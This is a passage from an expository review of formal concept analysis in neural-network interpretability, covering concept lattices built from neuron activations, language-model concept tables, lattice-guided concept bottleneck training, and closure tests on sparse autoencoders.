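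Endres and Földiák checked these results in two ways. First, they raised the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Some images lost crosses and moved up the lattice, as expected, but the structures they had described survived. Second, they shuffled the images among the recorded responses. The lattice kept the same shape, because its shape does not depend on the row labels, but an observer who did not know about the shuffling could no longer name the nodes. The evidence that the nodes mean something is therefore that people could name them before the shuffle but not after. Endres and Földiák call this a preliminary validation, and naming nodes by eye is subjective.

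They also used random tables of ten images and ten neurons to show how much a lattice depends on the share of cells with a cross. If each image activates a different neuron, the lattice has just 12 nodes: one per image, plus the top and the bottom. If each image activates two neurons, the sets begin to overlap, and at five neurons per image, the overlaps produce a much larger and taller lattice. A big lattice can therefore result simply from low thresholds.

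### Image networks and their activation functions

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (2022, revised 2026), Hirth and Hanika apply conceptual scaling to 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They use the last hidden layer, which has between 1,024 and 4,096 units. Their many-valued view consists of two tables of numbers. One lists each image's activations, and the other lists the weights from the units to each class's output. The columns in both tables are units, so one can measure the distance between an image and a class.

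To test this view, Hirth and Hanika assigned each of 100,000 test images to the class with the nearest row and measured how often the network had chosen the same class, a share they call fidelity. With Euclidean distance, fidelity ranged from 0.575 for MobileNetV1 to 0.999 for ResNet152V2, and 22 of the 24 networks were above 0.93.

These high figures are less surprising than they look. If o is the image's row and w the row of a class, the squared distance between them is

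‖o − w‖² = ‖o‖² − 2 o·w + ‖w‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the largest o·w − ‖w‖²/2. The network picks the class with the largest o·w + b, where b is the class's bias, a constant. The two rules differ only in the constant added to o·w, which hardly matters when the activations are large. The mean activation is 94 in ResNet152V2 but 0.4 in MobileNetV1, which also has the most widely varying weights and biases of all 24 networks. This may explain MobileNetV1's low score, although Hirth and Hanika attribute the score to the network's compact design.

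Hirth and Hanika then run a harder test on thresholded values. They put a cross in the table wherever an activation or weight is above zero, add a negated column for each unit, and repeat the comparison. The results depend heavily on the activation function, the formula that a unit applies to its input. Sixteen of the networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Their fidelity fell to 0.57 or lower, and to below 0.04 for 12 of them. The other eight use Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero, and their fidelity stayed between 0.76 and 0.96.

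Every class still had a distinct row in all 24 networks, so Hirth and Hanika conclude that perfect classification from the yes-or-no table is possible in theory. But with more than 1,000 columns, 1,000 rows filled in by coin tosses would almost certainly all be distinct too. Distinct rows are therefore very weak evidence that the thresholds have preserved what the network does.

To isolate the effect of the activation function, Hirth and Hanika trained networks of one design on photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They varied this function and the size of the last hidden layer, using six sizes from 16 to 512 units, and trained ten networks for each combination. The ranges below cover all six sizes.

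| Activation function | Fidelity with real values | Fidelity after thresholding at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh (squeezes values into the range −1 to 1) | 98–100% | 94–98% |
| ReLU | about 100% | 80–90% |
| Swish | about 100% | 77–90% |
| Linear (leaves values as they are) | about 100% | 56–82% |

Hirth and Hanika attribute ReLU's poor results to its lack of negative values, which makes it hard to say what a negated column should mean. That can't be the whole explanation, because linear units take positive and negative values about equally often and did worst. Tanh, by contrast, pushes strong inputs toward −1 or 1, and Hirth and Hanika observed that it separated positive from negative values most clearly. A threshold does little damage when few values lie near it, as the penguin's 0.6 does in the invented example.

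Even Tanh units lost some distinctions. Hirth and Hanika added a final layer of 16 Tanh units to several well-known networks. In one of the resulting tables, one variety of cherry had the same row as plums, and in another, two kinds of apple shared a row.

Negated columns also made the lattices very large. With them, exactly half of all cells have a cross, so the tables are as dense as the densest of Endres and Földiák's random ones. The lattices for 16 units had between 126,000 and 135,000 nodes, compared with 5,200 to 6,600 without negated columns. For 32 units, there were more than three million nodes. Hirth and Hanika suggest fitting thresholds to the data or using thresholds at several levels as a possible remedy for ReLU networks, but they did not test the latter.

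### Tables read from language models

Another way to fill the cells is to use a language model's predicted probabilities. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, used masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in text. They took sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___", put an animal or a behavior into one blank, and read off the probability of each candidate for the other. For each table, they combined the probabilities from three phrasings by taking either the average or the highest. They then took logarithms, rescaled them so that the lowest value in the table became 0 and the highest 1, and put a cross wherever the rescaled value exceeded a threshold. Thresholds near 0.6 worked best.

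The reference tables came from outside the models. One listed regions and their official languages from the database Wikidata, another was a human-compiled table of animals and 25 behaviors, and the third listed diseases and symptoms. The best model ranked the right answer first in 75% of cases for languages, but in only 8% for animals. Xiong and Staab also tested whether the probabilities could place objects in the right nodes. The F1 scores reached 0.71 for languages, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases. F1 combines the share of predicted crosses that are right with the share of true crosses found, and a perfect score is 1. The result for diseases required a model trained on biomedical text. On animals, that model did equally well when Xiong and Staab simply compared its internal vectors for animals and behaviors.

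One node in the language lattice contained the regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Nobody had supplied a name for this group, or for the aquatic egg-layers in the animal table. The procedure uses the same threshold for every column, which is a weakness. A common word is likely to get a higher probability after almost any sentence, so its column may fill with crosses regardless of the animal or region.

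Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each concept its own threshold and reads the table from the model's internal vectors. The rows are words from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that an eagle is a bird and a bird is an animal. The language model GPT-4o wrote the list of concepts, such as "can fly", and also marked which words have which concepts. Xiong then turned to three smaller open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and built a table from each in four steps:

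1. Represent each word by a vector v, the average of the model's last-layer activations over the word's synonyms.
2. For each concept, find a direction d that separates the words with the concept from those without. The formula is d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the two groups, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how each group spreads out, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable.
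3. Project all the words onto d, and set the threshold τ halfway between the averages of the two groups.
4. Put a cross in the table wherever v·d ≥ τ.

Xiong hypothesizes that such directions and thresholds give language models the structure of a concept lattice. The paper's central theorem is that, for any cut-off, the nodes of the resulting table form a complete lattice. Wille's Basic Theorem already guarantees this for any table, and Xiong acknowledges in the appendix that the result is standard once the table is fixed. According to the appendix, a higher cut-off typically makes the lattice coarser. However, it can also make the lattice finer, as in the example where the penguin lost its cross.

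Evidence for the hypothesis must therefore come from a match with another table or hierarchy. Xiong reports two such comparisons. The figures here are for the best of the three models in each domain.

| Domain | Words × concepts | F1 for the table, against GPT-4o's labels | F1 for the order, against WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 × 100 | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| Plants | 7,704 × 145 | 83.2% | 71.4% |
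| Food | 2,506 × 184 | 80.1% | 75.6% |
| Events | 1,009 × 60 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| Cognition | 2,802 × 107 | 75.4% | 69.6% |

Random directions scored between 45% and 50% on the table and between 33% and 51% on the order, so the vectors clearly contain much of what GPT-4o wrote down. It is less clear how much we can infer about a lattice, because even if 95% of the cells were right, a row of 100 columns would have about five errors on average, and a single cross can create or remove a node. The labels also come from another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the models under study.

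WordNet is a more independent standard, but the comparison with it tests pairs of words rather than nodes and does not use closures. To decide whether A is a kind of B, Xiong averages how strongly A has each concept, giving more weight to the concepts that B has strongly. The directions also come from GPT-4o's labels, so those labels may account for part of the 77.1%. Running the same test on the labels alone would show how much.

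A further experiment looked for the nodes above and below pairs of words. For dog and wolf, the top results for the node above included "predator" and "canine", which is reasonable. For horse and zebra, the results for the node below included "pony", "stallion" and "mare". None of these is a zebra, but everything in that node should be both a horse and a zebra. The published formula may be partly responsible, because it gives the lower node the smaller of the two scores for each concept, whereas a lower node in a lattice has all the concepts of both nodes above it.

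### Training a network on the lattice of its classes

*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari et al., ICML 2026) needs no thresholds because its tables come from annotations. The rows are classes and the columns are concepts. Experts annotated one of the three datasets, AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. For the other two, ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, a language model wrote the concepts and a filtering step reduced them to 700 for 100 classes. Every photograph of a class gets the same row, so a photograph of a white stork is marked as having a long orange beak even if the beak is out of view.

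Density again affects the size of the lattice more than the number of cells does. The AwA2 table has crosses in 37% of its cells, and its lattice has 64,315 nodes. The ImageNet100 table has nearly 17 times as many cells, but less than 3% of them have crosses, and its lattice has only 1,593 nodes.

These lattices describe the annotations, not a network. Vemuri and colleagues use them as a training target for FoCA-CBM, a concept bottleneck model that learns concepts at several depths instead of only at the end. They assign the lattice's broad groups of classes to early parts of the network and its narrow groups to later parts.

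We can use the six animals as classes to show how the matching works. We can arrange the 14 nodes in levels by counting steps up from the bottom along the longest path. The first four levels have three nodes with one animal each, three with two, four with three, and two with four, so their average extents are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Image networks consist of a few successive blocks of layers. To measure how finely a block distinguishes the classes, Vemuri and colleagues sort its activations into as many clusters as there are classes and count the different classes in each cluster. They assign each lattice level to the earliest block whose average count is no larger than the level's average extent. If the blocks averaged 5.1, 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 animals per cluster, the level with three animals per node would go to the third block.

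At each chosen block, the network learns to predict the concepts that occur at that level and a group of candidate classes. The group for a class is the union of all extents at that level that contain it. For the duck, the group is every animal except the otter at the third level, the eagle, duck and penguin at the second, and only the duck at the first. The network multiplies each block's class scores by a factor between 0 and 1 from the previous chosen block. This factor is small for classes that the previous block predicted to be unlikely.

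| Test accuracy | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.6% |
| Best of ten earlier concept-based models | 88.3% | 93.1% | 79.1% |
| Lattice levels, all placed after the last block | 88.4% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| FoCA-CBM | 91.9% | 92.1% | 79.5% |
| Same training, hierarchy written by GPT-4 | 91.5% | 92.7% | 80.4% |

FoCA-CBM beats the ordinary bottleneck on all three datasets, but the table gives little evidence that the lattice itself is responsible, because a hierarchy written by GPT-4, with general sets of concepts inside more specific ones, worked about as well. On CIFAR100, stacking the levels at the end of the network worked better than spreading them out. Vemuri and colleagues also trained a model on ImageNet100 with the wrong group half the time, and accuracy fell from 91.4% to 29.0%. This shows that false groups are harmful,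 but not that closed sets are better than other sensible ones. The choice of level had a modest effect. On ImageNet100, three different choices for the earlier of two supervised blocks gave 88.3%, 91.9% and 91.0%.

The staged design has a clearer benefit for interventions, in which a person changes concept scores to correct a wrong answer. Vemuri and colleagues looked for the point where the correct class dropped out of the network's candidate group. The error is probably in a general concept if the network confused a dog with an elephant, and in a more specific one if it confused a dog with a cat. They then changed randomly chosen concept scores at that point and let the later blocks recompute the answer. In four random sets of misclassified ImageNet100 images, this corrected more errors than changing scores at the last concept layer.

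They also switched off 1% of the concepts at random. On ImageNet100, FoCA-CBM dropped from 91.9% to 60.6%, but the version with GPT-4's hierarchy only from 91.5% to 89.2%. Vemuri and colleagues interpret the small drop as concept leakage, since the second model seems to get its answers from something other than the concepts it lost. But the drop could also be small because the remaining concepts overlap with the missing ones. FoCA-CBM's 31-point drop is also partly a weakness, since it means that errors in a few concepts can make the answer wrong. On AwA2, where 1% is about one concept, both models lost less than a point.

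## The closure test: can the model's units pick out a concept exactly?

A concept can predict a network's output even if nothing inside the network corresponds to it, so the closure test checks for a corresponding set of units. Zhang and colleagues take the units that are active on every instance of a concept, then find all the inputs on which those units are active together. The concept passes if these inputs are exactly its instances. The instances must also have at least one active unit in common. Otherwise a concept that applies to every input would always pass, because an empty set of units excludes no inputs.

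The returned inputs are the smallest set containing the whole concept that some combination of the available units can pick out. If that set includes inputs outside the concept, every other combination either includes those inputs too or misses part of the concept.

Here are four concepts tested on the animal table, with its five columns read as units:

| Concept | Its animals | Units active on all of them | Animals with all those units | Closed? |
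|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | bat, otter, platypus | fur | bat, otter, platypus | yes |
| Aquatic egg-layer | duck, penguin, platypus | aquatic, eggs | duck, penguin, platypus | yes |
| Land animal | eagle, bat | flies | eagle, duck, bat | no |
| Has feathers or flies | eagle, duck, penguin, bat | none | all six | no |

"Land animal" fails because the only unit that eagle and bat share is "flies", which is also active on the duck. The plain test uses only active units, so it can't use the blank cells under "aquatic" to exclude the duck. If we add a "not aquatic" column, eagle and bat are the only animals with both "flies" and "not aquatic", so the concept is closed.

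Hanika and Hirth (2020) prove in *On the Lattice of Conceptual Measurements* that joining columns with "and" always gives a closed set, while using "or" or "not" may not. The concept "has feathers or lays eggs" is still closed, but only because every feathered animal in the table lays eggs.

One way to let the test handle "not" is to give every unit a negated column, as Hirth and Hanika did for their image networks. A unit's inactivity can be informative. In one of their fruit networks, when three particular units were all at or below zero, the fruit was orange in about 54% of cases. But negated columns also make the test easier to pass. In the plain animal table, three of the six animals (duck, bat and platypus) are closed as single-animal concepts. Adding all five negated columns makes all six closed, because no two animals have the same row. "Has feathers or flies" still fails, because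 none of the ten columns holds for all four of its animals.

The result also depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose someone adds a gull to the table, with the same crosses as the duck. The concept "duck" was closed before, but now its closure includes the gull. If the units and thresholds stay fixed, adding inputs can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass. New instances of a concept can only shorten the list of units that all its instances share, so any outsider already in the closure stays there. Adding units has the opposite effect, because it can exclude outsiders but never let new ones in.

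### Weaker versions of the test

Zhang and colleagues also use a weaker property, which they call label-closed. A concept is label-closed if its closure contains no other whole concept from the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary is "bird", "mammal" and "land animal". The closure of "land animal" is eagle, duck and bat, which includes neither all the birds nor all the mammals. "Land animal" is therefore label-closed, even though its closure wrongly includes the duck.

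Whether a concept is label-closed depends on what else is in the vocabulary. Adding "duck" as a concept stops "land animal" from being label-closed, although the units and the animals stay the same. Nesting can also stop a concept from being label-closed, even when it matches a unit exactly. "Mammal" matches the unit "fur" exactly, but it is not label-closed if "bat" is also in the vocabulary, because its closure then contains the whole of another concept. A high share of label-closed concepts is therefore a poor guide to how many match exactly, and the two figures were far apart in the language-model experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

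Another way to weaken the test is to tolerate a few misses. In real networks, a unit that detects stripes may be silent on some striped things, and the strict test then ignores it. Zhang and colleagues' language-model experiments therefore count a unit as covering a concept if it fires on at least 70% of the concept's instances. They use a toy example to show what can go wrong. A concept has five instances, and there are three other inputs:

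- Unit a fires on all eight inputs.
- Unit b fires on instances 1 to 4 and on one outsider.
- Unit c fires on instances 2 to 5 and on no outsiders.

Under the strict rule, only unit a qualifies, and the closure is all eight inputs. Under the 70% rule, all three units qualify, but they are active together on only three of the five instances. The resulting set is not a closure because it omits two of the concept's instances, and a closure must contain all of them. The problem gets worse with more units. If ten units each fire on 90% of the instances and their misses are independent, all ten fire together on only about 35%.

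Zhang and colleagues usually take the single covering unit that fires on the fewest inputs. Here that is unit c, which fires on four of the five instances and nothing else. But a single unit can't represent a concept that needs two, such as the aquatic egg-layers.

### Closure and completeness are independent

Predictive completeness ignores the units and closure ignores the outputs, so neither result tells us the other. To see this, take a vocabulary with only one concept, either "land animal" or "fur", and a network that outputs one of these two properties:

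| | Network outputs "land animal" | Network outputs "fur" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept "land animal" (not closed) | 6 of 6 right, completeness 1 | 3 of 6 right, completeness 0 |
| Concept "fur" (closed) | 4 of 6 right, completeness 0 | 6 of 6 right, completeness 1 |

If the output is "land animal", the concept "land animal" predicts it perfectly but isn't closed, while "fur" is closed but doesn't help predict it. Most of the furry animals are aquatic, and so are most of the others, so the best guess is always "not a land animal", which is right for 4 of the 6 animals.

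A network can compute "land animal" by giving the unit "aquatic" a negative weight, so a concept can fail the closure test and still be exactly what the output depends on. It would be a mistake to delete a concept from an explanation because it failed this test.

Adding a concept to the vocabulary can never lower completeness, since the best predictor can ignore it. But each added concept is another one that could fail a closure test.

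### From one concept to a whole vocabulary

People combine concepts when they explain a network, for instance by saying it responds to land animals with fur. There are usually far too many combinations to test each one.

Hanika and Hirth (2021), in *Quantifying the Conceptual Error in Dimensionality Reduction*, provide a way around this. They developed it for methods that compress a table into fewer columns, but it also applies to concept vocabularies. Let K be the original table, with units as columns, and let S be a derived table, with human concepts as columns. Each table has its own closed sets of rows, written Ext(K) and Ext(S). The conceptual scaling error consists of the sets that are closed in the derived table but not in the original:

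error = σ⁻¹[Ext(S)] \ Ext(K)

The map σ links the rows of the two tables. If both tables have the same rows, σ maps each row to itself. If the rows of K are photographs and those of S are classes, σ sends each photograph to its class, and σ⁻¹ sends a set of classes to all the photographs in those classes. If the error is empty, σ is a scale-measure, which means that the units can form every group of inputs that the vocabulary can.

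For example, let the vocabulary for the six animals be "fur", "bird" and "land animal". The derived table has seven closed sets:

- All six animals, the furry animals, the birds, the bat alone and the empty set are also closed in the original table.
- Eagle and bat (the land animals) and the eagle alone (the only land bird) are not.

The conceptual scaling error therefore contains two of the seven sets. Both involve "land animal", the only concept of the three that fails the closure test.

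A vocabulary has no conceptual scaling error if each of its concepts is closed. Apart from the set of all rows, every closed set in the derived table is either the extent of one concept or the overlap of several, and overlaps of closed sets are closed. If A and B are closed, the closure of their overlap must lie inside the closure of A, which is A, and likewise inside B, so it lies inside the overlap. So if "fur" and "bird" both pass the closure test, "fur and bird" also passes and doesn't need to be tested.

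This takes a number of steps at most proportional to concepts × inputs × units. With 100 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 16,000 units, that is 16 billion simple steps, which a computer can do easily. Checking every closed set in the derived table could take far longer, because there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

The same check shows which concepts are faulty. Dropping them removes the whole error, but it can also remove closed sets that were correct. Without "land animal", the example vocabulary can no longer single out the bat, even though the units can. Hanika and Hirth give a more extreme case with three inputs. Each input has its own unit, and each of three concepts applies to a different pair of inputs. All three concepts are faulty, but any two of them together correctly pick out a single input. If we drop all three, we can no longer tell the inputs apart.

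One can keep every correct set by giving each its own column, described as a combination of units. The bat would become "fur and flies". But there may be a huge number of correct sets. Dropping concepts can also reduce completeness. If the network outputs "land animal", removing that concept from the example vocabulary lowers completeness from 1 to 0.

A conceptual scaling error of zero also does not mean that a vocabulary is rich enough, since a vocabulary with no concepts at all would have an error of zero. Hanika and Hirth use six tastes to summarize a table of seven ice creams and nine ingredients. The summary creates no false closed sets, but it keeps only 10 of the original 16 nodes.

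### An experiment on eleven data sets

To find out how often compression creates false closed sets, Hanika and Hirth applied a standard method to eleven tables. None of them came from a neural network. The method, binary matrix factorization, finds a compressed table with far fewer columns, along with a second table for translating it back into the original columns. Hanika and Hirth aimed for roughly the square root of the original number of columns. They then looked for false closed sets in both the reconstruction and the compressed table. For seven of the data sets, both lattices were small enough to compute in full:

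| Data set | Wrong cells in the reconstruction | False closed sets in the reconstruction | Faulty columns in the compressed table | False closed sets in the compressed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 8.3% | 7 of 26 (27%) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Hayes-Roth | 11.3% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 |
| Domestic animals | 3.2% | 68 of 148 (46%) | 6 of 10 | 15 of 34 |
| Zoo | 5.5% | 347 of 442 (79%) | 2 of 7 | 4 of 25 |
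| Chess players | 2.8% | 224,673 of 229,585 (98%) | 24 of 26 | 4,280 of 4,334 |
| Mushrooms | 6.2% | 10,598 of 10,742 (99%) | 7 of 11 | 116 of 139 |
| HIV-1 protease | 4.6% | 229 of 303 (76%) | 12 of 13 | 236 of 330 |

The share of wrong cells is a poor guide to how many closed sets are false. The reconstruction of the chess table had the fewest wrong cells, yet 98% of its closed sets were false. The reconstruction of the diagnosis table had about three times the share of wrong cells but the smallest share of false closed sets.

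Cell accuracy is especially misleading for a table with few crosses. In a table of martial arts fights, only 0.1% of the cells had a cross. The method reconstructed the table as completely blank, so only 0.1% of the cells were wrong. All 44 columns of the compressed table were faulty, and they all marked the same 93% of rows.

Dropping faulty columns can also remove correct closed sets, as happened with the table of domestic animals. The table lists 41 animals and 55 purposes for which people keep them, such as milk or racing. Its compressed version had 19 correct closed sets and 15 false ones. After Hanika and Hirth dropped the six faulty columns, only seven closed sets remained, so the repair removed all 15 false sets but also 12 correct ones.

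These counts don't measure how serious the errors are. A set with one wrong row counts the same as a set with hundreds, and one faulty column can make a great many combinations wrong. Hanika and Hirth did not compare their results with tables in which the same number of cells had been flipped at random, so it is hard to tell whether the compression method did unusual damage or whether a few wrong cells of any kind would disrupt closed sets this much. Either way, having mostly correct cells is not enough reason to trust a table's closed sets.

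### Which concepts can ReLU units separate?

A concept can fail the closure test because the network lacks a suitable unit, or because no unit of that type could pick it out exactly. Zhang and colleagues analyze the second case for sparse autoencoders with ReLU units. Such a unit is active when a weighted sum of the network's activations exceeds a fixed value, so the boundary between active and inactive is flat: a point in one dimension, a line in two, or a plane in three.

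If the activations consist of a single number representing the temperature of water, one unit can detect "hot" by being active above 40 degrees. "Lukewarm" takes two units, one active above 20 degrees and one active below 40. But no combination of units can detect "hot or cold", because units that are all active at both 5 and 80 degrees are also all active at every temperature in between.

The general version of this argument uses convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Zhang and colleagues prove three results:

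- One ReLU unit can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the convex hull of its instances does not touch the convex hull of the other inputs.
- A combination of ReLU units can do so exactly when the convex hull of the instances contains none of the other inputs. (If there are infinitely many inputs, they must not come arbitrarily close to the hull either.)
- A combination can fit the concept as closely as desired over all possible activations, including those that no collected input produces, exactly when the concept's own region is convex, apart from differences that have zero probability.

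The second result has a simple proof when the set of inputs is finite. Any combination of units that is active on all the instances is also active on their whole convex hull, so it can't exclude an outsider inside the hull. If no outsider is in the hull, a unit with a flat boundary can separate each one from it, so one such unit per outsider is enough to exclude them all.

For the third result, Zhang and colleagues also bound the error for smoothly rounded regions in r dimensions. When m is large enough, the error from using m flat boundaries is at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many units in three dimensions, but about 181 times as many in 16 dimensions. A close approximation may therefore be possible in principle but require far too many units in practice.

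Unlike these theorems, which are about units that someone could build, the closure test is about the units a model already has. "Land animal" failed the test because of the available units, not the geometry, since a new ReLU unit that computes 0.5 minus the value of "aquatic" would separate land animals from the others.

This is probably the usual situation in large networks. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than 100 dimensions, a new data point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images were outside the hull of the training images even in a 64-dimensional space of learned features. If each input is outside the hull of all the others, it is also outside the hull of the instances of any concept it doesn't belong to. Some combination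 of ReLU units could then separate any set of inputs from the rest, even an arbitrary one. The second condition would therefore rarely rule out a real concept, but meeting it would be weak evidence that the concept is meaningful, because arbitrary sets would meet it too.

The third condition is harder to meet, since it also covers activations between the collected inputs. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts form convex regions in the mind's space of similarities. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, looked for something similar in networks. They picked pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class and took ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations. They ran the rest of the network on these points and counted how many it put in that class. They found approximate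 convexity in models of images, audio, text, human movement and medical images. Part of this convexity comes from the networks' design, because the final step of a typical classifier always produces convex regions at the last layer. The result also concerns the classes the network assigns, which may differ from the human concepts.

Top-K autoencoders have different limits. They keep only the k units with the highest scores on each input and set the rest to zero, so whether a unit is active also depends on the other units' scores. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three units and k = 2, where the scores at a point x are 1, x + 2 and 2 − x. The first unit is active at −2 and at 2, but not at 0, where both other units score higher. A single Top-K unit can therefore represent a concept such as "hot or cold", which no combination of ReLU units can. But at most k units can be active together,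 so any combination of more than k units picks out nothing.

The number of combinations is unlikely to be an obstacle, since 1,000 units allow 500,500 combinations of one or two. Training is a more likely obstacle, because it rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations with few active units, not for matching human concepts exactly.

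## What closure tests have found in sparse autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on sparse autoencoders for artificial points, photographs, review sentences and language model activations. The units often came close to a human concept but rarely matched one exactly, and the results depended heavily on how many units were active at once.

### Clusters of points and photographs

In the simplest experiments, the inputs were points in a plane and each concept was a cluster of them. One cluster had others around it, so no single straight boundary could separate it from the rest. For this cluster, the best ReLU unit reached an F1 score of 0.41 (1 is a perfect match), and seven units together reached 0.89. Top-K units, which can activate over less regularly shaped regions, went from 0.44 for one unit to 0.96 for three. These scores are from the best of ten training runs, so a typical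 run would do worse.

The pattern was less clear for the 15 concepts from real data, which were ten classes of photographs and the ratings of review sentences from one to five stars. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts scored highest when several units were combined. But 12 of the 15 got their best score overall from a single unit in a Top-K autoencoder.

Zhang and colleagues also trained autoencoders without any photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. With those photographs in the training data, a single Top-K unit had matched tench with an F1 of 0.98. Without them, the best combination of units reached 0.80, and the other nine classes were almost unaffected. About 94% of the images the ReLU version picked out were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench images. A class that scores poorly while the others hold steady may have been missing from the training data. This is a weak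 signal, because the experimenters knew which class was missing and tench was the easiest class to separate from the rest.

The closure test used 12 overlapping clusters and the strict rule, under which a unit counts only if it fires on every training point of the concept. With about two active units per point, 59% of the concepts in ReLU autoencoders and 76% in Top-K ones were merged, meaning that they had the same closure as another concept. With about 64 active units, 75% of the concepts in ReLU autoencoders and 73% in Top-K ones were label-closed, meaning that their closures contained no other whole concept. A concept whose points share more units has more ways to exclude its neighbors, which would explain the difference.

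The closures also formed a hierarchy, although no cluster lay inside another. On average, an inner cluster's closure covered 92–95% of its outward neighbor, while the outer cluster's closure covered only 70–73% of the inner one. This is probably because a ReLU unit fires on everything to one side of a line. A region that covers an inner cluster tends to include whatever lies farther out, while a region that covers an outer cluster can leave out the middle. Someone who saw only the lattice could easily mistake this hierarchy for one of general and specific concepts.

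Such a mistake affects how units are named. Zhang and colleagues picked the best units for each concept and named each unit after the concept it fitted best. The name was wrong in at least 80% of cases when the concept's closure contained another whole concept, but in less than 5% when the concept lay inside another's closure and its own closure contained no other concept.

### First letters in a language model

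The language-model experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The inputs were the 168,964 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary that consist only of English letters. The concepts were the 26 possible first letters. Each token followed two lines of examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the activations came from layer 12. A linear probe could predict the first letter from these activations with 96% accuracy.

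Zhang and colleagues examined 36 existing autoencoders, half ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000 to 65,000 units and an average of 18 to 694 active units per token. They used the 70% rule to assign a node to each letter. Among the units that fire on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens, they chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. The tokens on which that unit fires are the extent of a node, because the tokens on which any single unit fires always form a closed set. A letter had no node if no unit qualified or if the chosen unit fired on more than half of all tokens.

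They then compared letters and nodes on held-out tokens, again using 70% as the threshold for one set containing another. A letter matched its node if the node contained at least 70% of the letter's tokens and at least 70% of the node's tokens started with the letter. Across the 36 autoencoders and 26 letters, 61% of the letters were label-closed, but only 5% matched their node. No single unit matched a letter exactly.

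The gap between 61% and 5% comes from nodes that are too large. In the most common case, the node contained nearly all the tokens that start with its letter, and did not contain the whole set for any other letter, but it was 2.7 times as big as its own letter's set. The node for b, for example, included "getBean" and "listBox". Each letter's node contained 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3–27% of those with it in neither first nor second place. The units seem to have learned roughly "the letter is near the start" instead of "the letter comes first".

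Even that description is rough. A language model's rule for the b node scored 0.93 on a sample of held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so an overly broad rule could still score well. This is a good reason to distrust unit descriptions tested only on balanced samples.

The 61% depends heavily on how one chooses the node. An alternative is to take all the units that fire on at least 70% of a letter's tokens and keep only the tokens on which they all fire. The resulting set contains less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 99% of cases for ReLU autoencoders and 84% for Top-K ones, and almost no letters are label-closed. The 5% is more robust. Choosing the unit with the best F1 gives the same unit in 63% of cases, and still only 5% of letters match. But the 70% threshold is arbitrary, and Zhang and colleagues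 only partly checked others.

### Why nested concepts do not stay nested

Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the node for "st" should lie inside the node for "s". To test this, the researchers used 1,628 concepts, including letters, prefixes, capitalized words and lists such as weekdays. These concepts formed 1,614 nested pairs, or 58,104 across the 36 autoencoders. As a control, the researchers replaced the smaller concept in some pairs with a random subset of the larger one.

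| Pair | Nested | Merged | Not nested | Larger concept has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix in letter (st in s) | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random subset of the letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in group (weekdays in time) | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random subset of the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| All 58,104 pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

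(In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed.)

Only 0.8% of pairs kept their order, and the other columns show different kinds of failure. In a merged pair, the smaller concept has no node of its own. For example, the smallest unit that covers "wa" is the one for "w". The last column counts larger concepts that are missing by the 70% standard.

The pairs that are not nested are the most interesting, because random subsets of a letter's tokens rarely produce them. In one autoencoder, "tw" had the same node as w instead of a node within t's. The t and w units both fire on tw tokens, since both letters are near the start, and the procedure picks the w unit because it fires on fewer tokens overall. So tw belongs under both letters in the autoencoder, whereas the human hierarchy is a tree that places it only under t.

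The 0.8% therefore makes the damage look worse than it is. In 78–98% of pairs where the larger concept had a node, depending on the kind of concept, that node still contained the smaller concept. Pairs usually failed because the smaller concept had no suitable node inside the larger concept's node. A stricter rule requiring a unit to fire on every token of a concept would not help. It would guarantee the order, but the larger concept would have no node in 96% of pairs.

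Zhang and colleagues also mapped each concept to its node and then back to the smallest concept that contains at least 70% of that node. Only 0.3% of concepts, and 6% of letters, returned to themselves. Another 37.5% of concepts came back as a broader concept, and none as a narrower one. This would be expected if nodes are usually larger than the concepts they stand for.

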